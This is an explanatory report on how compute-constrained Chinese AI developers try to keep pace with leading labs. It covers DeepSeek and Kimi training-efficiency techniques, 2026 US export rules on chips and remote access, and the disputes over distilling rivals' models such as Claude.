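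An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers brought results for longer.

A lack of experiments could also slow down AI research, even at a company with millions of AI researchers. If compute and labour are complements, the pace of research has a ceiling that more labour can't raise. Economic studies of other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. Forethought considers most of these too low for AI research, for several reasons:

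- The studies observed changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to capital, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude.
- They measured the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- Bottlenecks tend to be weaker over longer periods, because companies reorganise their work around whatever they have in abundance. AI researchers might do this within weeks.
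- More efficient methods let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability.
- There are several ways to make progress with few large experiments, such as stopping bad ones early or improving the software around a model, and only one has to work.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times the present pace or higher. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. These numbers are mostly judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and σ is close to zero, such an acceleration is very unlikely.

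### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

When progress speeds up, as it did with the first reasoning models, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. If AI researchers doubled the pace from 14 to 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index, an eight-month lag would grow from about 9 points to 19. A seven-month lead means having about five times the follower's effective compute if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but about 800 times as much if it grows 100,000-fold.

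Epoch AI expects AI systems that do research to matter much more within a few years, and thinks they could widen the capability gap between leaders and followers even if the compute gap stays fixed. How badly this hurts followers depends partly on whether the leaders sell access to their best models. If they do, a follower can use AI researchers as good as the leaders', though fewer of them. If the leaders restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the follower has to do its research with weaker models.

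A compute bottleneck would limit the leader's advantage. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, no number of AI researchers could make the leader's research more than five times as fast as at the start. A follower with a tenth of the compute would later reach a ceiling a tenth as high, so the leader's advantage in research effort could not grow beyond tenfold. If there is no such ceiling and the feedback sustains itself, the leader's head start keeps getting more valuable as long as the acceleration lasts.

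## Training with fewer and weaker chips

A developer that can't get more chips can try to get more training out of each one. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good case to study because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the chips, running time and engineering used to train it. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export controls that the United States introduced in 2022. The H800 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

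### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek pre-trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under eight weeks, using 2.664 million chip-hours. It used another 119,000 chip-hours to increase the amount of text the model can handle at once, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

This figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and test runs, and because it is a rent for chips, it also excludes salaries. If final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, the range Denain and Wu estimate for three other companies, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 chip-hours are probably too few to include training that model.

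Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, on a similar amount of text. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, about one-eleventh as many as Llama. Almost all of the saving in chip-hours therefore came from doing less arithmetic per token. DeepSeek's other engineering kept its chips about as productive as Meta's, even though DeepSeek's chips had slower connections and its model design sends far more data between chips.

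### What each technique saves

V3 does less arithmetic because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a small component called a router scores 256 groups of parameters, or experts, for each token. The model then uses the eight highest-scoring experts and a shared one that is always active. A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token, though it would also be more capable. Gundlach's team estimates that mixture-of-experts cuts the arithmetic needed for equal capability by at most half, so better data and other methods must also have helped V3 compete with Llama.

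Idle experts still take up memory, so DeepSeek spread them over many chips. But if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind while the others wait. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

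The second technique, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. When a transformer generates text, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. With MLA, the model instead stores a much shorter list of numbers from which it can reconstruct both. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this cuts the memory needed by up to 93.3%, so the same memory can hold the data for up to about 15 times as much text. MLA mainly lowers the cost of serving users and of reinforcement learning, where the model writes long answers. It contributes little to the low cost of pre-training.

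V3 also does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If one number in a large set is extreme, scaling the whole set to fit it leaves too little precision for the rest. DeepSeek therefore scales small groups separately, using groups of 128 for intermediate results and 128 × 128 for parameters. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products too roughly, with errors of almost 2% in one test, so DeepSeek's software moves the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of the model stay at higher precision. DeepSeek first tried the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

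The last technique deals with the slow connections. A token's experts are often on other machines, and the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has each chip work on two batches of text at once, calculating with one while data for the other are in transit. If all the communication overlaps with calculation, training takes about half as long. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because connections within a machine are about three times as fast as those between machines.

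Leaders can use most of these techniques too, so mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit arithmetic don't narrow the gap in compute. But hiding communication helps most where connections between chips are slow, so it benefits developers with restricted chips more than the leaders, whose unrestricted chips have faster connections.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The two best-known Chinese models of 2026 use the same basic approach on a larger scale.

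| | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters in use for each token | 37 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts chosen by the router | 8 of 256 | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The usual formula, 6 × parameters in use × tokens, gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, three times as much as for V3, 16 months earlier. If DeepSeek's compute had grown fivefold a year, the leaders' rate, it would have increased almost ninefold over those 16 months.

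Much of V4's new engineering reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. In some layers, the model merges the stored data of every four tokens into one entry, then uses only the entries that seem most relevant. In others, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, layers of the first kind use 1,024 of about 250,000 entries, and layers of the second kind use about 7,800. DeepSeek estimates that at this length, V4 Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor V3.2 would need. The savings are smaller for short texts, and pre-training starts with sequences of only about 4,000 tokens, so the 73% reduction in operations does not apply to V4 Pro's pre-training as a whole.

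Training was also less stable for V4 than for V3. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return V3 to an earlier saved state because of a jump in the loss. V4's loss did jump, and returning to a saved state helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers and found two techniques that kept training stable, but it does not fully understand why they work. For a developer with little compute to spare, such instability is an additional risk of building larger mixture-of-experts models.

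Moonshot AI claims in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its K3 model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same compute. Moonshot attributes the gain to changes in architecture, training methods and data. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters that Moonshot released in 2025. Both models use linear attention, a still disputed form of attention that needs less compute, in about three quarters of their layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 such layers out of 93 in K3. Moonshot therefore had experience with the design before it built a model 58 times as large.

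K2 came out a year before K3, so the claimed efficiency gain is 2.5× a year. Most estimates of progress in methods across the field are 3× a year or more. Even if the claim is correct, K3's efficiency probably did no more than keep pace with the field, and Moonshot relied on size for much of the improvement. K3 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as V4 Pro, so it needs more than twice the compute for the same amount of text. Moonshot also emphasises size in its announcement, noting that it had the largest open model for nine of the preceding twelve months. Customers pay for this size too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a cheap substitute for American models.

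K3's size also makes memory a problem again. Even at 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H800s can hold. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 chips.

The claims about efficiency come from the developers, and outsiders can check only some of them. Because the models are open-weight, anyone can count their parameters and experts and measure how much memory they need. Checking V3's chip-hours would require DeepSeek's records, and checking K3's 2.5-fold gain would require training models of both designs at several sizes. V3's figures are at least plausible, because they imply that each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of its top speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its top speed with 8-bit ones.

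### Three ways to get compute despite export controls

Chinese developers can use chips they already have, rent chips abroad or switch to Chinese ones. DeepSeek took the first approach with V3, which it trained on H800 chips presumably bought before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. Owning chips protects a developer from new restrictions on buying or renting, but its compute stops growing, so it falls further behind every year.

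Since January 2026, Chinese developers have also been able to apply for newer chips legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, used to presume that it would refuse such applications. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers them case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new policy covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and the US government takes a 25% fee. The rule in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Even if Chinese companies could use the whole quota, they would receive fewer of these chips than American companies do.

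Renting chips is faster and needs less money at the start. It was also largely outside the export controls, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity exports nothing, because the chips never leave its data centre. After Washington tightened its rules in 2023, many Chinese companies rented chips in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A change in the rules can take away all of a company's rented compute within months, whereas a company that owned its chips would keep them but be unable to add more.

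Access to Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series, does not depend on American licences. But China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training, according to Triolo. Training also needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. One failed chip may force a large run to stop and restart from its last saved state, whereas a failure while serving users disrupts only a few requests. Developers must also rewrite software that they had tuned for Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek had tuned its software for V3 in great detail.

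### From DeepSeek's failed attempt to later training on Huawei chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek never completed a successful training run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the model, and the release was delayed.

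If this account is right, DeepSeek chose the wrong hardware and recovered. By April 2026 it had released V4 Pro, which was about as far behind the leading models as Chinese models usually are. It could do this because it still had Nvidia chips to return to. A developer with only Chinese chips would have to solve such problems before it could train a large model.

Since then, Chinese developers have moved more work to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tested V4's method for hiding communication on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reports that it runs the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good conventional software does. DeepSeek also calculates that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second needs about 160 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to hide V4 Pro's expert traffic, and that more bandwidth would hardly help. This suggests that Huawei's chips could be useful for such models even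 if their connections are slower than those of the best Nvidia chips.

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) describes post-training V4-family models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all of their parameters. This goes beyond running a finished model, but it is a much smaller test than pre-training. Post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, although its share has since grown at many developers.

An AFP article in The Straits Times says DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on chips it designed itself. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem these companies have solved until a developer releases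 a competitive model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### The American rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a test of how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units and the limit is equal to about 750 H100s.

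BIS wrote the rule broadly to prevent evasion:

- The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a developer can't split one large system across several sites.
- The rule covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies and access through intermediaries. In Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm notes that it also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies.
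- It applies to chips that a data centre has already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence of their own, except when the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

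The rule mainly targets China but covers companies from more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.

The limit is far too low for training a frontier model. On 750 H100s, V3's final run would take about five months. At the same speed per chip, pre-training V4 Pro would take over 14 months, and pre-training a model of K3's size on the same amount of text would take two and a half years. But most small experiments fit easily below the limit. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his study needed no more than eight H100s. The rule therefore restricts large runs much more than the search for new methods, at least until researchers have to test their ideas at full size.

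The rule still allows renting with permission from BIS, which considers applications case by case. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule's legal basis may be weak. BIS had supported a bill to extend controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to do so. WilmerHale notes that BIS now seems to be claiming this power without a new law.

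### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date, according to two unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. One of them said that Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person blamed the missed date partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The rule is unlikely to have caused it, since the rule only took effect in November.

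Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases: it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up for the loss. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could come out around the middle of 2027. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release its next model around January 2027.

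These estimates come from unnamed people, and neither company responded to Reuters. The sources may also want to influence American policy or prepare investors for bad news. Moonshot's longer interval assumes the worst case, that it loses all its overseas compute. The deadline for existing providers was still almost three months away when Reuters published the report.

Because of the rule, Nvidia has already told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries it lists, and Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe, but the limit applies there too. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

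On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, a developer without the compute for a very large model could still release a competitive one, though the same design would presumably also help developers with more compute.

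### Delay or the start of failure

The reports describe a delay in reaching a fixed goal. If Moonshot releases K4 in mid-2027 instead of January, it reaches the intended level about six months late. The lag formula gives a similar figure for a developer whose compute doesn't grow for a year. If the leader's compute grows fivefold in that year and both improve their methods equally, the compute gap becomes five times as large, which adds about seven months to the lag at *G* = 15. The added lag remains even after the follower's compute starts growing as fast as the leader's again.

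Whether a developer can stay close to the frontier depends on how long the shortage lasts. In July 2026, K3 was probably four to six months behind the closed frontier. Another seven months of lag would put Moonshot about a year behind, and it might still find customers for cheaper or open models. But if each release took 12 months but brought only six months' worth of progress, the lag would grow by half a year every year. The developer would eventually lose any customers who need a model close to the frontier, along with the revenue to pay for its next model.

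Moonshot is more exposed than a developer with its own chips, because its compute could shrink rather than just stop growing. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both worked with Huawei to build systems that use Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers that have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, though Chinese developers may later become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

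Some people in the Chinese industry think the restrictions will speed up the development of domestic chips. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the curbs could be "an accelerator", and that the shift will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term but a huge boost for domestic replacements. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly need to rely on Chinese chips.

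The argument that restrictions speed up the development of Chinese chips is strongest for software. While Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips, they had little reason to spend months adapting their training software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei had few demanding customers to help it find faults. The restrictions change this quickly, but they do much less for production, because determined customers can't make up for missing factories and manufacturing equipment. To return Chinese developers to their earlier lag behind the leaders, the supply of domestic chips would have to replace the lost Nvidia capacity and also grow faster than the leaders' compute for some time. Anthropic's compute spending alone has been growing about fourfold a year.

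## Learning from the leaders' published work and model outputs

A developer with too few chips can save some compute by building on richer developers' work. It can read their papers, hire their staff, or try to reproduce a result knowing little more than that it exists. It can also train its own model on the outputs of theirs. Epoch AI asks whether each of these methods helps the constrained developer more than the leader.

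### Published methods and moving staff

Methods spread through papers, conversations between researchers and job changes. Followers therefore avoid much of the research cost that Epoch AI considers the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. But leaders learn from followers in the same way. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's technical reports as easily as Z.ai can, and anyone can inspect the design of open-weight models. The closed leaders publish little about their best models, so they may even gain more from this exchange than they give away.

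Staff also move both to and from the leading developers. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French developer Mistral AI, and Qian names Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, among prominent people who returned to China from the United States. But many others leave universities, which have little compute, for the richest companies. Researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

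Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a company's market value grows by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. This effect seems too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. But the estimate is weak evidence, because market value is a poor measure of research efficiency.

Copying a method also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles in those three months.

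### Reproducing a result without the recipe

Sometimes a follower learns only that something is possible. This can still be valuable, because the follower can then put its effort into a goal it knows someone has reached. Epoch AI gives two examples.

In 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Within seven months, a small team of academics built a similar model called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own model.

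RoseTTAFold, a model built by academics, scored an average of 80.3% for matching the true shapes of proteins from a prediction contest. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, about half as far from a perfect score. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a chart, estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes that the academics' 64 chips ran at 30% of their top speed. At 60%, RoseTTAFold would have used nearly as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall, which suggests that the academics came close to DeepMind's methods but did not match them.

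The other example is reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first ones, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was longer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek got there. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each a reward *r* for being correct and in the right format. The training software then compared each answer with the others:

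*advantage* = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Suppose that 4 of R1-Zero's 16 answers to a question are correct, and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Over 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

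OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying o1's hidden reasoning. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is right, DeepSeek didn't need to copy it, at least for mathematics, and knowing that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning may have been enough.

This kind of knowledge helps all of the inventor's competitors, including rich companies, which can probably use it faster than a constrained developer can. Epoch AI heard an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A constrained developer can therefore gain on the company that made the discovery without gaining on that company's rich rivals.

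### How distillation works

Researchers call the more capable model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A developer usually proceeds as follows:

1. It collects questions and tasks in the fields where it wants its model to improve.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer removes wrong, repetitive or badly written answers. In mathematics and programming, software can do much of this checking.
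4. The student, which has already been through pre-training, learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
5. The developer continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own.

In the original form of distillation, if the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training minimises

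−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

summed over all possible tokens. A rival's customer normally sees only the token *w* that the teacher chose, so training minimises −log *q*(*w*) instead. If the teacher considers one word 60% likely and another 40%, the original method conveys both numbers at once. With finished text, the student has to see many examples to learn the same thing.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who helped develop the open model Olmo 3, prefers to call today's distillation "training on synthetic data." In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes it as perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving models. It also reduces the compute a developer needs. Generating the synthetic data for Olmo 3 took millions of chip-hours, and a developer that can't get that many chips can pay for answers from a rival's model instead.

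### What distillation saves

DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, on another set of competition problems called MATH, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Parameters in use for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
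| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion in total, about 21 times as many as the student. The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

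Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. One likely reason for the difference is that a student model can learn how to work through mathematics from examples, while GPQA's science questions also require many facts, and small models store fewer of them. OpenAI's "mini" models are likewise often weak at recalling knowledge. Part of the reduction on MATH probably also comes from the students learning to reason at length, which their developers could have achieved through reinforcement learning instead.

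*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1 by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 selected samples, which suggests that they learned from ordinary text. Epoch AI says instead that they learned from the full set of probabilities R1 assigned to possible next tokens, which rivals can't get from a closed model. If the smaller models did learn from text alone, a rival could get similar results from a closed model, provided that it could see the model's reasoning.

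At about 5,000 tokens each, the samples contain 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. By the usual formula, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost less than $2,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. That figure excludes the cost of generating the samples and Alibaba's much larger cost of pre-training Qwen.

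Much smaller datasets can be enough for a narrow skill. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, a model that was trained on only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. In *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35.1% on AIME 2025 after training on 50,000 carefully selected examples. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 600,000 reasoning examples, scored 22.0%.

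Fine-tuning datasets for general use have grown. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists about 10 million tokens for a well-known dataset from 2023, 500 million for one from 2024 and 10 billion for one from 2025.

A less capable model can be the better teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers and found that QwQ-32B produced the best students, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower on average than R1. Its students were 1.9% more accurate in programming and 2.6% more in mathematics than R1's. A developer may therefore be able to use an open-weight teacher without needing access to a closed one.

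Small models also tend to improve more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from reinforcement learning on their own attempts. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek found that a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 points across several benchmarks, while a similar model trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.71 to 58.91. A weak model probably gains less from reinforcement learning because it seldom finds a correct answer to learn from.

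### Whether distillation can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI had only indirect evidence about how distillation affects general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

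It gives four reasons to expect a gap to remain. Small students lose many of the teacher's abilities, and distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use. Leaders can withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Students also still need reinforcement learning, and their developers have to build the tasks and supply the compute for it themselves.

The estimate has weak points. Olmo 3 needed less data and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but neither saving converts directly into compute. The mini models also had help from their own developer, which could give them much more than finished answers. No study has measured the saving directly by training otherwise identical large models with and without a rival's outputs.

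The guess fits the observed lags. At *G* = 15, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10 months behind. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag to four months. Constrained developers usually trail by four to eight months, so this is at the short end of the range. But better methods could also explain these lags.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that it mainly gives a model its first examples of a new skill, often through about a million prompts. Extensive filtering and reinforcement learning follow, and they account for a growing share of the final performance. A rival's answers can't replace this later training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes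 most of the compute.

### The shortage of data

Pre-training depends on text from the web, which is in limited supply. DeepSeek already used more than twice as much text for V4 Pro as for V3. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but each repetition teaches the model less, and after enough repetitions the model mostly memorises the text.

This shortage affects the leaders first. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much text, so a constrained developer can keep using new text for longer. But the leaders can use their extra compute to generate artificial text or to clean the text they have.

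Qian argues that China's large population gives its developers little advantage in pre-training data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and popular Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese and American developers therefore pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western text.

Post-training needs material that developers can't collect from the web. A lawyer may have to write example answers, or a programmer may have to build an environment, a simulated workplace where the model attempts tasks and software checks the results. Demand for such material is growing quickly. According to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by Qian, post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share is projected to fall from 67% to 7%.

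A developer with less money is at a clear disadvantage in getting post-training data. Distillation can replace some expert answers, but Lambert says good prompts are now often harder to find than answers, especially prompts that come with an environment for later reinforcement learning. Qian thinks China's post-training data industry is much less developed than America's.

This could change fairly soon. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that a data industry is easy to start and will grow in China once there is enough demand. Without distillation, independent developers would suffer most, because large companies have other sources of data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices.

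### The dispute of 2026

American developers forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs anyway (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Constantin reported a further accusation, against Alibaba (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026), and in September Reuters reported a much larger count (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

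| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba, April–June | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba, May–July | Over 151 million |

In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers, including Z.ai, and put their total at nearly 200 million exchanges. By that count, Alibaba accounts for about three quarters of the exchanges, although it is one of China's richest technology companies.

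The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, 75 times the fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3. Fine-tuning hardly needs that much data, so either the exchanges were shorter or Alibaba used many of them for something else, such as cleaning existing data.

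The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop the model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from the company's own changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

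Several outside experts doubted the White House's account. In Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute says that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that two weeks was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Anthropic had in fact first released Fable in June. Even a month would be too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it would be long enough to train it on some of Fable's answers near the end of post-training.

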